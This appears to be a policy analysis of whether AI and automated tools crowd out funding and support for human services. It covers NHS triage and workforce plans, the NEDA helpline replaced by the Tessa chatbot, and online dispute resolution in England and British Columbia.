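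Results on household action conflict as well. *Moderating spillover* found that thinking about one's own green behavior rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only under certain conditions, such as when the policy seemed to put the cost on individuals instead of industry. Werfel and the New Zealand team found reduced support more readily. Werfel's policy was a tax, so who pays may explain some of the difference.

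Raimi's review concludes that crowding-out effects are often small and that campaigners can avoid them. It recommends promoting specific actions that have a large effect, telling people how much those actions achieve, choosing actions similar to the desired policy, and presenting both as steps toward a larger goal. For instance, people who save energy to help the environment may become more supportive of environmental policy, while appeals to save money can weaken support or leave it unchanged.

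The advice about similarity seems to contradict Hagmann and colleagues, who found that only a default in the same policy area reduced support for the tax. Raimi cites an experiment that conflicts with that finding, in which encouraging college students to recycle plastic reduced their support for a campus nature-preserve fund. Both results make sense if people want two related measures when they see each as a step toward the same goal, but want only the easier one when they think both do the same job.

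An AI legal tool could be presented as a first step toward a lawyer ("Start your case here and a lawyer will take over") or as all the help a tenant needs ("Free legal help for every tenant"). The description may therefore affect support for lawyers as much as the tool's quality does, though none of these experiments tested legal help.

### What experiments on AI have measured

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, recruited 1,951 people for three experiments. In two of them, participants recalled a recent emotional event and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with a human stranger. They then had a five-minute text chat with one or the other, chosen at random. Afterward, 70.1% of those who had chatted with an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had chatted with a person.

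Most of the gap between the two groups arose because a short conversation with a stranger made people more willing to talk to a stranger again, rather than because trying AI drew people away from human help. Based on the size of each group, about 68% of the people who went on to talk to an AI had wanted one before the chat, and that share rose by only about 2 points. Among those who went on to talk to a person, about 62% had wanted an AI, and that share fell by about 17 points. If talking to a person has the same effect in public services, the larger danger may be that people who only ever use the AI never learn what human help is like.

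A longer study, conducted with OpenAI's cooperation, found a clearer shift toward AI. Its 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would discuss them with a person fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (participants could choose both). Among those assigned to talk about personal matters, the share choosing a person fell by about 10 points, but it barely changed among those assigned impersonal topics. However, 2,539 people had enrolled, and those who enjoyed the conversations less may have been more likely to leave.

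In Hirschman's terms, these studies measure exit. They show whom people would personally turn to, not whether they would vote to close a counseling center. Someone can prefer to confide in a chatbot and still want the state to pay for therapists.

A British experiment dealt more directly with public services. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analyzed answers from 1,198 people, who each read three short descriptions of how officials handle taxes, welfare claims and bail decisions. In some versions humans did the work, while in others AI took over routine tasks and made the service more efficient. Three further versions each added a warning that the state would come to depend on AI and lose human expertise, that people might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

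When people read only about the benefits, their average trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but they also felt more strongly that they were losing control over it. The warning about dependence increased that feeling much more, from 4.14 among people who read about human officials to 5.43 on a scale of 1 to 7.

The same survey also gives a rough measure of support for AI in public services. Among people who had read about human officials, 45.4% wanted the state to use more AI. Wuttke and colleagues report the same percentage for people in that group who felt a lack of control, so one of the two figures may be an error. They drew their sample from a paid online panel and matched it to the British population by sex, age and political affiliation.

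Only 23% of people who read about AI's benefits wanted the state to use more of it. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that the AI described had largely met the demand. After reading a warning, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted less AI, depending on the warning. In the green default study, by contrast, people kept supporting a measure after learning how little it did. People may still accept a tool after learning that it achieves little, but turn against it after learning that it could erode human expertise or make decisions they cannot contest. If so, an agency that wanted to keep its tool popular would have a motive to disclose the tool's small effect but withhold these risks.

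In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 working-age British adults three writing and reading tasks (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). About half were encouraged to use ChatGPT and the rest were told not to. Those in the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses.

But the same people became more supportive of government spending on others. They were more likely to want the state to provide training for everyone who wished to improve their skills, though this increase came entirely from men. There was weaker evidence that they also wanted the state to guarantee jobs and support the unemployed. The researchers attribute this to people expecting AI to benefit them personally and worrying about workers who would lose out.

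This is the only AI result here that bears on support for a public service, and it goes against crowding out. But ChatGPT did not replace the training participants wanted the state to provide, and a tool that teaches new skills might have had the opposite effect. The experiment is also old by AI standards, and only 30% of participants used ChatGPT at least once a week. The University of St.Gallen, where Haslberger works, notes that people may worry more about their own jobs as AI becomes more capable and companies use it more widely.

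### An experiment on paying for human help

None of these AI studies gave people an AI service and then asked whether the public should keep paying for the human one. A researcher could do this in a city that is deciding whether to fund lawyers for tenants. The experiment would assign voters at random to five groups:

| Group | What people do before the funding question | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
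| Problem only | Read about tenants facing eviction | Measures support when nobody mentions a substitute |
| AI legal tool | Read the same text and use a free letter-writing tool for ten minutes | Tests whether the tool lowers support for lawyers |
| AI legal tool with its limits | Use the tool and read that it cannot act for a tenant in court | Tests whether disclosure restores support |
| AI tutor | Read about eviction and use an AI tutor for ten minutes | Tests whether any good experience with AI has the same effect |
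| Printed template | Read about eviction and fill in a standard letter | Tests whether any cheap help has the same effect |

The last two groups serve as controls, as the retirement default did in Study 2. If support fell only among people who used the legal tool, neither a general liking for AI nor the offer of some easy help could explain it. If the printed template reduced support just as much, the effect would not be specific to AI, although AI might still matter more in practice because it reaches far more people.

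Everyone would then vote on a program with a stated cost per household. Half would decide whether to start it and half whether to renew it, since people may defend lawyers they already have but see no need to hire new ones. To measure actions as well as opinions, the researcher could give each person $20 to divide between themselves and a legal aid office, and offer to send a message to the city council in their name. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether any effect lasts.

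The groups would have to be larger than those in most of the carbon tax studies. If 60% of voters support the lawyers when the tool isn't offered, an experiment needs about 475 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point drop, and about 1,500 to detect a five-point drop. Because people may react differently to starting a program and renewing one, each half of the experiment would need groups of this size.

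Tenants and city officials would need their own versions, because tenants are most likely to use the tool and to know when it fails, and officials decide what goes into the budget. Surveys can't measure actual campaigning, but a city already planning to introduce a tool could do so by starting in randomly chosen neighborhoods, then comparing how many residents from each neighborhood asked the council for lawyers.

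## Has automated health triage reduced investment in clinicians?

More than a decade ago, England's National Health Service (NHS) moved much of its phone triage (sorting people by urgency and directing them to the right help) from nurses to call handlers using software. Its record therefore covers actual staffing decisions rather than hypothetical votes. The NHS is now introducing AI triage too, and ministers expect to hire fewer staff than the previous government planned.

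### From nurses to call handlers

Doctors traditionally decided who needed urgent care outside office hours. Nurses later took over much of this work on a national phone line called NHS Direct. In 2010 the NHS began to pilot a replacement, NHS 111, and in March 2014 it closed NHS Direct.

The people who answer the phone at NHS 111 are not clinicians. They assess a caller's symptoms with a program called NHS Pathways, which follows medical rules to recommend a next step, such as an ambulance, an appointment or self-care. In the early years, each shift often had only one or two clinicians to support them.

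For *Has the NHS 111 urgent care telephone service been a success?*, Pope and colleagues (2017) observed five NHS 111 sites for 356 hours and then analyzed data from all 44 sites in England. They concluded that the service had achieved "significant labour substitution".

That is displacement, and it would also be crowding out if the NHS then spent less on clinicians than it otherwise would have, but the records are too poor to show whether it did. More than half of the cost data were typically missing, and Pope and colleagues could not establish whether NHS 111 was cost-effective. They warned that cheaper staff do not necessarily save money, because the NHS may need considerably more of them to do the same work.

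### More work for ambulance crews

The strongest evidence of NHS 111's effects comes from its pilots. In a controlled before-and-after study published in 2013, Janette Turner and colleagues at the University of Sheffield compared four pilot sites with three areas that did not yet have the service. The study covered 3.6 million people and 36 months.

Pope and colleagues found that ambulances attended significantly more incidents, although the number of emergency ambulance calls did not change significantly. *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services* reports that the pilots had no significant effect on the use of emergency departments or urgent care. So replacing nurses on the phone did not reduce the need for clinicians elsewhere.

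One likely reason is that people without clinical training choose the safer option. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* cites studies in which such call handlers were too cautious. In one study, fewer than 70% of the callers they referred to an ambulance or an emergency department then went to an emergency department. But handlers in that study were also sometimes not cautious enough. Of the callers advised to look after themselves, 11% went to an emergency department within 48 hours, and staff there judged that 88% of this group had urgent needs.

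Between early 2014 and July 2016, the share of NHS 111 calls that ended with an ambulance rose from 10.8% to 12.5%, and the share that ended with advice to go to an emergency department rose from 7.4% to 9.0%.

Clinicians also returned to the phone service. By 2017 the NHS planned to pass more callers to nurses and general practitioners (GPs), the doctors patients normally see first. Pope and colleagues thought this looked very similar to NHS Direct and asked whether it was "merely the reinvention of an old wheel". According to *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery*, call handlers now refer about half of all callers to an urgent care provider, where a clinician assesses them again. In most other countries, a clinician does the first assessment.

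### Satisfied callers and angry doctors

Most users found NHS 111 adequate. In surveys from 2014 to 2016, 87% of respondents were very or fairly satisfied. But GP leaders had called the service "dreadful" in 2013, and newspapers blamed it for deaths.

These surveys measured satisfaction with the service, not support for employing more nurses. Professionals and journalists continued to criticize the service, so it still faced some pressure.

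Satisfaction surveys can also miss people who never got through. In 2022 nearly 3.7 million callers, or 18% of the total, hung up before they reached an adviser, according to *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call*.

### Did the website replace the phone line?

In 2017 the NHS launched NHS 111 online, which lets people answer the triage questions themselves. According to *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service*, the NHS designed it to add to the phone service. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* instead describes it as a way to reduce demand for the phone line and free resources for other urgent care.

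Turner's *NHS111 online evaluation* (2019) tested whether the website reduced phone calls. It compared trends in nine areas over the three years before the launch and the year after it. The main outcomes were phone contacts and costs, and the researchers also interviewed staff about the effects on their work. This design can detect whether the website replaced phone calls, but data on staffing budgets would be needed to show whether the NHS then invested less in clinicians.

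Nationally, the phone line got busier. It had more than 15 million users in 2016, took over 19 million calls in the 2019–20 financial year, and received 20.6 million in 2022. These totals rule out an overall drop in calls as people moved online, but they can't isolate the website's effect because the pandemic alone could have changed how many people called.

The website also sends most of its users to other services. Of the 661,987 online sessions completed in April 2024, 43% ended with a referral to primary care, mostly GPs and similar services, 21% ended with an ambulance or emergency treatment, and only 8% ended with advice on self-care. A triage tool can do the work of a triage nurse, but most of the people it assesses still need someone to treat them.

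### An AI triage tool for GP practices

The newest tool, My NHS GP, uses AI to question patients in the NHS's smartphone app and adapts its questions to their answers. It then directs them to a service, such as a pharmacy or a GP appointment, or gives clinicians information to help them decide whom to see first. In July 2026 the NHS announced it would speed up the rollout. The tool is due to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and all users of the app by April 2028, according to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*.

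The case for the rollout rests on a pilot at a 23,000-patient practice in rural Sussex. The number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%, and patients remained as satisfied as before. Ragu Rajan, a doctor there, said the tool "hasn't replaced our judgement" but had given staff more time to use it.

A shorter phone queue does not necessarily mean less work for the practice. Suppose 100 people used to queue and 71 do now. If the other 29 send their requests through the app and still need an appointment, doctors have just as many patients to see, and they have more if the app's convenience leads another 20 people to ask for help. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* pointed out that NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool, whether requests had moved online or whether the practice's total workload had fallen.

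Pulse also reported that NHS England had earlier said the tool was necessary because the "money isn't there" to meet demand for GPs in other ways. This favors the rival explanation to crowding out, that the shortage of money came before the tool.

Patients will still be able to contact their practice in the usual ways, and many may prefer to. In a survey by the Health Foundation, a British think tank, only 49% of respondents were willing to use My NHS GP.

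### The leaked workforce plan

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported on a leaked draft of the NHS's next ten-year workforce plan. Wes Streeting, who had just resigned as health secretary, had apparently overseen the draft. Staff numbers would grow by 1.1% to 2% a year, down from 2.6% to 2.9% in the previous Conservative government's 2023 plan, according to pharmaphorum's *Doctors dismayed by report of NHS AI proposal*.

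These differences look small but add up over ten years:

| Plan | Growth per year | Growth over ten years | Staff after ten years for every 1,000 at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 plan | 2.6% to 2.9% | 29% to 33% | 1,293 to 1,331 |
| Leaked draft | 1.1% to 2% | 12% to 22% | 1,116 to 1,219 |

The NHS workforce would still grow under the draft, but after ten years it would be 6% to 16% smaller than under the 2023 plan. If AI caused any of that difference, that would be crowding out, even though employment rises.

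To provide as much care as under the 2023 plan, each member of staff would have to do between 6% and 19% more by the tenth year. Productivity would have to grow by about 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points a year on top of any growth the 2023 plan already assumed. NHS productivity grew by an average of only 0.6% a year between 1996–97 and 2018–19, according to the Health Foundation's *Getting the next workforce plan right* (2026). The government's target is 2% a year for the next three years. In a 2025 survey that the Health Foundation helped to run, experts expected growth of about 0.7% a year over five years and 1.0% a year over ten.

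The Health Foundation also found mixed evidence that new technology saves staff time. Some tools added tasks or slowed existing ones. Even when a tool does save time, patients may not benefit. Only 27% of clinical staff said they would probably spend a spare hour on patient care or other direct clinical work, while 17% said they would probably cut their overtime. Planners who count every hour saved as an hour of care will therefore hire too few people.

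### How much of the slowdown is due to AI?

Officials wrote in the draft that technology could "completely substitute" for some roles. The government has not made a final decision, but the draft already links AI directly to lower staffing.

However, the draft also gave reasons that had little to do with AI. It called the existing recruitment targets "a path to financial ruin" and argued that a 50% rise in the number of doctors over ten years had not improved care. It also said the NHS would need fewer staff if it treated more people at home or in local clinics instead of in hospitals.

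The slowdown was also public knowledge long before the leak. In July 2025 the government published a ten-year health plan that forecast fewer staff by 2035 than the 2023 plan had. According to the Health Foundation, the government expected to manage with fewer people partly through a better mix of skills in each team and partly through technology that saves staff time.

The reported figures don't show how much growth would have been planned without AI. Publishing two staffing forecasts, one with the expected savings from AI and one without, would have answered this. The King's Fund's *Securing the NHS workforce for the future* calls planning for fewer staff "a valid political choice", but argues that the government must show why it expects the NHS to cope.

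The 2023 plan would have increased the number of fully qualified GPs by only 4% by 2036–37, compared with 49% for hospital consultants. The new draft shifted the balance toward GPs. Pulse's *NHS workforce plan must ensure GP numbers rise at faster rate* quotes the Financial Times as reporting that "up to 49,000 more GPs might be needed by 2035", which was "23% more than in the 2023 plan". These two figures are hard to reconcile, and 49,000 may be the total number of GPs rather than an increase.

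Either way, the authors wanted more GPs, the doctors whose patients My NHS GP assesses. This is some evidence against the idea that AI triage in particular is reducing investment in clinicians, because GPs would be a natural place to save money if officials thought the tool could do much of their job.

Nurses would fare much worse. Their numbers would rise by 50,000, compared with the rise of 170,000 to 190,000 over a decade that was planned in 2023, according to the Royal College of Nursing's *NHS workforce plan 'must be paused'* (2026). The college is a union as well as a professional body, so it has an interest in these numbers.

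### Unions and campaigners respond

The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, responded to the draft with *NHS workforce plan appears to be a "massive, dangerous gamble" on AI* (2026) on the day the Financial Times published its report. In it, the BMA's workforce lead, Amit Kochhar, said AI can help doctors but cannot replace them. Kochhar added that the UK had 3.4 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 4.6 in Germany, and that some fully qualified GPs could not find work.

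In June, six organizations representing more than a million NHS staff asked the new health secretary, James Murray, to pause the plan. They included the BMA, the Royal College of Nursing, the union Unite and the Royal College of Emergency Medicine. In their letter, they argued that the plan risked overstating the short-term gains from AI "without sufficient evidence or safeguards". They wanted the final plan to explain how AI would be used and how the NHS would protect staff and patients, but they did not oppose AI as such.

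The campaign group Keep Our NHS Public started a petition under the slogan "NHS Staff not Artificial Intelligence". In *Oppose the new Health Plan*, the group argued that technology should not become an excuse for cutting staff, and said that some NHS staff still worked on computers that took ten minutes to load.

The plan did not appear that summer, but crediting the protests would be a mistake. The government had first promised it for summer 2025, then for spring 2026. In July, Murray told a parliamentary committee that the work was "largely done". Samantha Jones, the health department's most senior civil servant, linked the latest delay to the prime minister's decision to step down, according to Pulse's *'Refreshed' NHS workforce plan delayed again due to 'potential political change'*. By December, ministers were expected to publish the plan in 2027, according to PoliticsHome's *The NHS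 workforce debate is focused on the wrong questions* (2026).

In October, ahead of the government's budget, the Royal College of Nursing asked for more money in *The Case for Investment in Nursing Education in England* (2026). The chancellor, John Healey, used the budget to announce a review of NHS productivity and AI. Pye (2026) reported in *Budget 2026* that the review was part of a "digital overhaul" of government intended to reduce spending, although Healey said it would let staff "spend time with patients, not admin".

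### Did pressure for clinicians weaken or grow?

Pressure from organized professionals clearly grew, at least in public. The prospect of AI replacing staff gave unions and campaigners something to oppose together, and six organizations with different members signed the same letter. This resembles the backlash that can follow when a substitute alarms people instead of reassuring them.

Unions would probably have fought slower hiring even if nobody had mentioned AI. Staff numbers grew by only 1,200 in the year to March 2026, the smallest rise in 13 years, according to the Royal College of Nursing. The My NHS GP service had not yet expanded beyond its first trial, so it cannot explain that slowdown. In November, Keep Our NHS Public blamed government cuts and restructuring for a threat to existing jobs (*100,000 NHS jobs at risk*, 2026), even though it had campaigned against AI in May.

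The order of events makes it less likely that patient satisfaction led to the plan. Officials made the plan while professionals were still complaining loudly, and gave technology as one of their reasons. This is consistent with officials using AI to justify a decision, but also with their sincerely believing that it would reduce the need for staff.

Pressure could still weaken later, since a profession that grows more slowly will have fewer members to pay for campaigns in 2035. How patients will respond is even less certain, because hardly any of them had used the AI tool when the protests began. Because the rollout is gradual, researchers could study this by comparing complaints, GP vacancies and support for hiring more staff at practices that get the tool early and similar ones that get it later.

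### A helpline replaced by a chatbot

The clearest case of an organization closing a human service and offering a chatbot instead is the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit. Its helpline had run for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. The helpline had only five or six paid staff and two supervisors, and relied on 90 to 165 volunteers at a time, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*.

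On March 27, 2023, the helpline staff formally told NEDA they had voted to form a union. Four days later, NEDA told them on a call that they would lose their jobs in June. NEDA's board chair said during the call that it would wind down the helpline "with a transition to Tessa", a chatbot, around June 1.

The timing suggests that NEDA wanted to get rid of the union. NEDA's leaders denied any connection and said the helpline could no longer cope. The number of people contacting it had more than doubled since before the pandemic, and many were suicidal or suffering abuse. Volunteers without crisis training had to deal with them, which increased NEDA's legal risk and insurance costs. The helpline did not immediately answer 46% of first contacts, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for an answer.

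Staff agreed that the service was under strain. They said they were overwhelmed and poorly supported, and more of them were leaving. But a staff shortage can be a reason to hire more people as well as to close. Faith Fischetti, a volunteer, asked why NEDA could not have both a human helpline and a chatbot that screened users and sent them to a crisis line if necessary.

Tessa could not do the helpline's job. It gave preset answers and guided users through a course on body image. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, had led its development with money that NEDA provided in 2018. Her team wanted to reach the 80% of people with eating disorders who never get formal treatment. In a small study, college students who used Tessa became less worried about their weight and shape than a comparison group, and the difference was still there after six months.

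For someone with no other help, that was a benefit. But NEDA was now offering the same tool to people who had been able to talk to a person, often one who had recovered from an eating disorder. Fitzsimmons-Craft said Tessa was not an open-ended listener in the way the helpline may have been. Her team had also published research showing Tessa could miss warning signs. Tessa congratulated one user who gave "Don't eat" as a healthy eating goal.

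If NEDA closed the helpline because of the union or legal risk, it might have done so even without its chatbot, Tessa. But Tessa let NEDA's leaders present the closure as a transition to something new. The claim that Tessa crowded out human support depends on whether they would have closed the helpline without a replacement, and we can't tell that from their statements.

NEDA closed its helpline in May and took its chatbot, Tessa, offline within days of the first national radio report. People who came to NEDA for help then had neither service. An official said NEDA was updating the chatbot and would soon release a new version. Withdrawing Tessa did not lead NEDA to bring back the helpline staff the chatbot had replaced.

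## Did online courts replace courtrooms and legal aid?

In England and Wales, the government cut legal aid before it had an online court to offer instead, and it later dropped the part of that court meant to do some of a lawyer's work. The Canadian province of British Columbia built a working online tribunal that has taken over some disputes from judges. Both are attempts at online dispute resolution, which uses a website to settle legal disputes, with software, mediators or adjudicators in place of a courtroom hearing. Software has not replaced the staff in either place, but some people who would once have had a lawyer no longer do.

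### England cut legal aid first

Legal aid is public money that pays lawyers and advisers to help people who cannot afford them. In 2010 a new government told the Ministry of Justice to cut about £2 billion from its £9.8 billion budget. Parliament then passed the Legal Aid, Sentencing and Punishment of Offenders Act 2012 (LASPO), which cut legal aid from 2013. *Necessary but Insufficient?* (Byrom, 2025) cites official figures showing that central government funding for civil legal advice and representation has since fallen by a third.

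Because people still had disputes, many more went to court without a lawyer, and many struggled to present their cases. A cross-party committee of MPs concluded that the courts would need more money to cope. The government would not provide it without extensive reform, and that disagreement led to the digital program.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2010 | The Ministry of Justice has to find about £2 billion in cuts |
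| 2013 | LASPO's cuts to legal aid take effect |
| 2014 | Judges and court staff learn of a £375 million reform program |
| 2016 | A senior judge proposes an online court, and ministers announce that they will close more buildings |
| 2018 | The public starts using an online service for small money claims |
| 2019 | The courts service drops the online court's guided first stage from its plans |
| 2023 | The courts service has finished 24 of 44 projects and has less than £120 million left of £1.3 billion |

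Nobody had designed an online court when Parliament passed LASPO, so one could not have caused the act. Byrom traces the cuts to a government that wanted to spend less. The influence was mainly in the other direction, because LASPO left many more people in court without a lawyer, and officials then planned an online court for them.

### The stage that never opened

A working group led by Richard Susskind, a law professor, recommended an online court for people without access to a lawyer, drawing on projects in the Netherlands and Canada. Lord Justice Briggs, a senior judge, turned the idea into a three-stage design. First, software would ask people questions to help them understand their legal problem, point them to advice, and help them fill in a claim and submit documents. Next, court officials supervised by judges would try to settle the case, for example through mediation. If that failed,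 a judge would decide it online, by phone or from the written documents.

Briggs considered the guided questions the most important part of the online court and said that without them it would be "as unnavigable as before". But by January 2019 the courts service had stopped mentioning them in its plans. Under the revised plan, people's first contact with the court was still the claim form.

The new service for small money claims was a good online form rather than an online court, because cases that did not settle still went to a physical hearing. Someone who lost legal aid in 2013 therefore got neither a lawyer nor the software meant to help people without one.

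A promised substitute might still weaken pressure for the human service if MPs believe the substitute will arrive. Showing that this happened would require evidence that ministers or MPs declined to restore legal aid because they expected the online court to meet the need. Byrom's history instead points to the lack of public money, which is enough to explain why the cuts lasted.

In November 2023 ministers and senior judges announced a different plan, under which private companies and charities would build the online advice and settlement services. Common data standards would let those services pass unresolved cases to the courts. But Byrom found that only 3 of 365 companies on a government-funded list of legal technology firms offered consumers digital dispute resolution.

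The government has therefore had to keep paying for online legal help itself. One recent project was a website for separating families, meant to "divert cases away from the family courts, where appropriate". This shows that officials see online guidance as a way to reduce the courts' work, but not that they would have paid for lawyers if they had not funded the website.

### Selling courthouses to pay for reform

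Technology was more directly linked to court closures. HM Courts & Tribunals Service, the agency that runs the courts, told Parliament that the number of court and tribunal buildings fell from 605 in 2010 to 332 in 2019, a drop of 45%. The House of Commons Justice Committee's *Court and Tribunal reforms* (2019) reports that half of magistrates' courts closed between 2010 and 2018, along with more than a third of county courts, which hear most civil claims.

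Many of these closures came before the new online services, and the courts service said the buildings were underused, in poor condition or close to another court. But in 2016 ministers and senior judges said they would close many more courts to fund investment in a smaller, more modern set of buildings. Sales of old courts covered more than 22% of the cost of the reform program, so in effect they helped pay for its digital services.

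The plans for later closures are stronger evidence that technology mattered. The courts service would close those buildings only if it could move enough hearings out of court and work more efficiently. As the reforms fell behind schedule, it delayed the closures and cut their number from 96 to 77. If tight budgets had been the only reason for the closures, officials would have had no reason to keep more courts open when the software was delayed.

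### "Additional to, rather than substitutions for"

In 2019 the courts service told the committee that all its digital services were "additional to, rather than substitutions for, existing routes". People could still use paper forms. The service also said that video hearings and online processes were not a like-for-like replacement for physical hearings.

The committee nevertheless found a court system in "administrative chaos", with serious staff shortages. Witnesses described missing files and unanswered phones. Almost all courts had closed their public counters. Diane Astin, a housing solicitor, said counter staff used to help tenants apply to stop an eviction and make sure a judge heard the case before the eviction date. The courts service had moved much of this contact to call centers, but in June 2019 they answered only about three-quarters of their calls.

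Both accounts can be accurate, because paper filing and in-person hearings can remain available without enough staff to support them. A tenant could still file on paper and appear before a judge, but the court might be farther away, with nobody at the counter to explain the form.

The courts service calculated that in 2019, 95.1% of people could reach their nearest magistrates' court by 9:30 a.m. if they left home after 7:30 and used public transport, down only slightly from 96.7% in 2010. But the district judges' association reported that after Rotherham's county court closed, only 30% of Rotherham tenants attended their eviction hearings in Sheffield, a 15-minute train ride away, compared with 41% of Sheffield tenants. This is some evidence that even a short journey may put people off, though it doesn't prove that the closure caused the gap, because the association's figures don't include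 Rotherham's attendance before the closure.

The online services also brought benefits. The courts service used to send back 40% of divorce applications because people had filled them in wrongly, but it sent back fewer than 1% of online applications. In the new money claims service, 35% of defendants responded, up from 21% under the old system. Defendants who never respond can lose without a judge hearing their side, so the online services helped people as well as saving work.

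Judges, magistrates, lawyers, housing charities, police officers and the court staff's union told the committee about problems with the closures or staff cuts. The committee asked the government not to close any more courts without an independent analysis of the closures so far. As with NHS triage, the loudest objections came from professionals and organized groups.

### The staff cuts that did not last

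The courts service had the equivalent of more than 17,000 full-time employees in 2014–15 and about 16,000 in July 2019. It expected to need 11,300 by the end of the reforms, about a third fewer than at the start, partly because software would do some of the work.

Online courts did not replace courtrooms and legal aid. HM Courts & Tribunals Service's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) reports an average of about 16,300 full-time equivalent staff. The courts received over 4.6 million cases that year, compared with 4.4 million heard in 2018–19. The agency now works from 350 venues, though it may count them differently than it did in 2019. In February 2026 it received its largest ever multi-year funding settlement, with no limit on how many days the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, can sit.

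The digital program did not permanently crowd out money for judges and court staff. The new money followed a backlog of more than 80,000 cases in the Crown Court, which handles serious criminal cases. Ministers have to answer for a backlog like that, but people who give up a civil claim because they have no lawyer aren't counted in any court's backlog. In a survey published in 2020, the Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal profession's regulators, estimated that 3.6 million people a year had an unmet legal need involving a dispute. This difference in visibility may help explain why the courts regained funding while civil legal aid remained far below its old level.

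### How British Columbia's tribunal works

The Civil Resolution Tribunal opened in 2016, initially handling disputes between condominium owners and the bodies that run their buildings. In 2017 it added small claims of up to C$5,000. It replaced the courts as the usual place to take both kinds of dispute.

Suppose someone wants a C$600 deposit back from a former roommate. Sykes, Dickson and colleagues (2020), in *Civil Revolution*, describe the steps this person would go through:

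1. A free program called the Solution Explorer asks questions about the problem, then provides legal information and tools such as a template letter. It follows rules written by people instead of generating its own advice. Everyone has to use it before making a claim.
2. If the letter does not work, the person pays a fee and files a claim, and the two former roommates try to negotiate online.
3. If they cannot agree, a case manager helps them exchange offers and look for a settlement.
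4. If that fails too, a tribunal member with a law degree reads both sides' evidence and makes a binding decision, usually without a hearing. A court can enforce it.

People used the Solution Explorer 35,146 times in the year to March 2025, and a quarter of those uses led to a claim, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report*. The tribunal takes this as a sign that many people solved their problems themselves. Others may have given up or had a problem the program did not cover.

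The later steps depend on people, and salaries and benefits make up 83% of the tribunal's spending. Between March 2022 and March 2025, the tribunal grew from 65 to 94 employees and from 15 to 25 case managers. Over about the same period, new disputes per year grew by 66%. The average time to resolve a dispute rose from 208 to 277 days in the latest year. The tribunal blames rising demand and a budget, set by the provincial government, that does not pay for enough staff.

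Demand rose, as it can when a tool makes it easier to ask for help. The province paid for more staff, but not enough to keep up. Users are still mostly happy with everything except the delays, as in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2026) for June, which had 41 responses. Most people probably use the tribunal only once or twice, so even those who wait nine months have little reason to campaign for a bigger budget afterward.

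### A tribunal that keeps lawyers in the background

In most cases the law requires people to represent themselves before the tribunal, so that a party who can afford a lawyer doesn't have an advantage over one who cannot. The rule does not apply to motor vehicle claims. Children and people with impaired capacity may have a representative, and the tribunal can make other exceptions. A lawyer can still advise someone privately or help draft their arguments.

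Some lawyers found new work this way. The Legal Education Foundation's *How do lawyers feel about British Columbia’s Civil Resolution Tribunal?* quotes Oscar Miklos, a lawyer who sells "strategy sessions" to people in condominium disputes. Few of his clients had been willing to spend the C$10,000 that such a dispute might once have cost. Each client now pays him less, but he has more of them. However, Miklos had adapted well to the tribunal, and other lawyers willing to discuss it for the article were hard to find.

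The rule also gives the tribunal's members more to do, because they have to spot procedural problems that a lawyer might otherwise raise. In 2024 the province's Supreme Court, its main trial court, overturned a tribunal decision about alterations to a condominium. It held that when the law makes people represent themselves, the tribunal must actively consider whether its procedure is fair. That may mean holding an oral hearing even if nobody asks for one.

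### What 49 users thought

Sykes and colleagues surveyed 49 people who had used the tribunal. Of the 21 who had also been to court, 14 found the tribunal easier and 13 were more satisfied with it. Seven of the people who had filed a claim, or 18%, said they would have done nothing without the tribunal, so for them it did not replace a courtroom or a lawyer.

But 13 people found the process confusing, and 13 doubted the tribunal was neutral, mostly because they thought it favored condominium corporations over individual owners. Only three people, one who filed a claim and two who responded to one, wanted a lawyer and were willing to pay but could not have one represent them.

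Human help seemed to make the software much more useful. Of the 20 people who had help using the Solution Explorer, 16 said it gave them most or all of what they needed, compared with 5 of the 29 who used it alone. A friend or adviser appeared to be as useful as a lawyer. People who can find a helper may differ in other ways, so the survey can't show that the help caused the whole gap. Still, about half of all respondents wanted an easier way to contact a support worker in person.

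The participants were volunteers, and the researchers recruited some of them through a Facebook group for condominium owners, many of whom were in conflict with their buildings' councils. The results cannot show how common these views are among all users. No participant had brought a motor vehicle claim, the type of claim over which the tribunal's role was most contested.

### When injury claims moved online

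Drivers in British Columbia must buy basic insurance from a public company, the Insurance Corporation of British Columbia (ICBC). It lost more than C$1.3 billion in the 2017–18 financial year. Consultants had warned that premiums would have to rise by 30% unless the system changed. At the time, injured people could sue the driver at fault, often with a lawyer who charged nothing up front and took 25% to 33% of the payout.

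In April 2019 the province capped payments for pain and suffering from minor injuries at C$5,500 and gave the tribunal power over injury claims of up to C$50,000. The Trial Lawyers Association of British Columbia sued. It argued that the change took powers the constitution reserves for the higher courts and made it harder for injured people to get justice. Its members also stood to lose a large source of income.

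The lawyers won at first. In March 2021 the chief justice of the province's Supreme Court struck down the tribunal's power over these claims. Administrative Law Matters' *Section 96 and British Columbia’s Civil Resolution Tribunal* (2021) called the ruling "perhaps even monumental". In May 2022 the Court of Appeal reversed that decision, two to one. The majority rejected the finding that the tribunal denied people access to justice and held that provinces may experiment with new ways of providing it (Gambrill, 2022). Canada's Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal.

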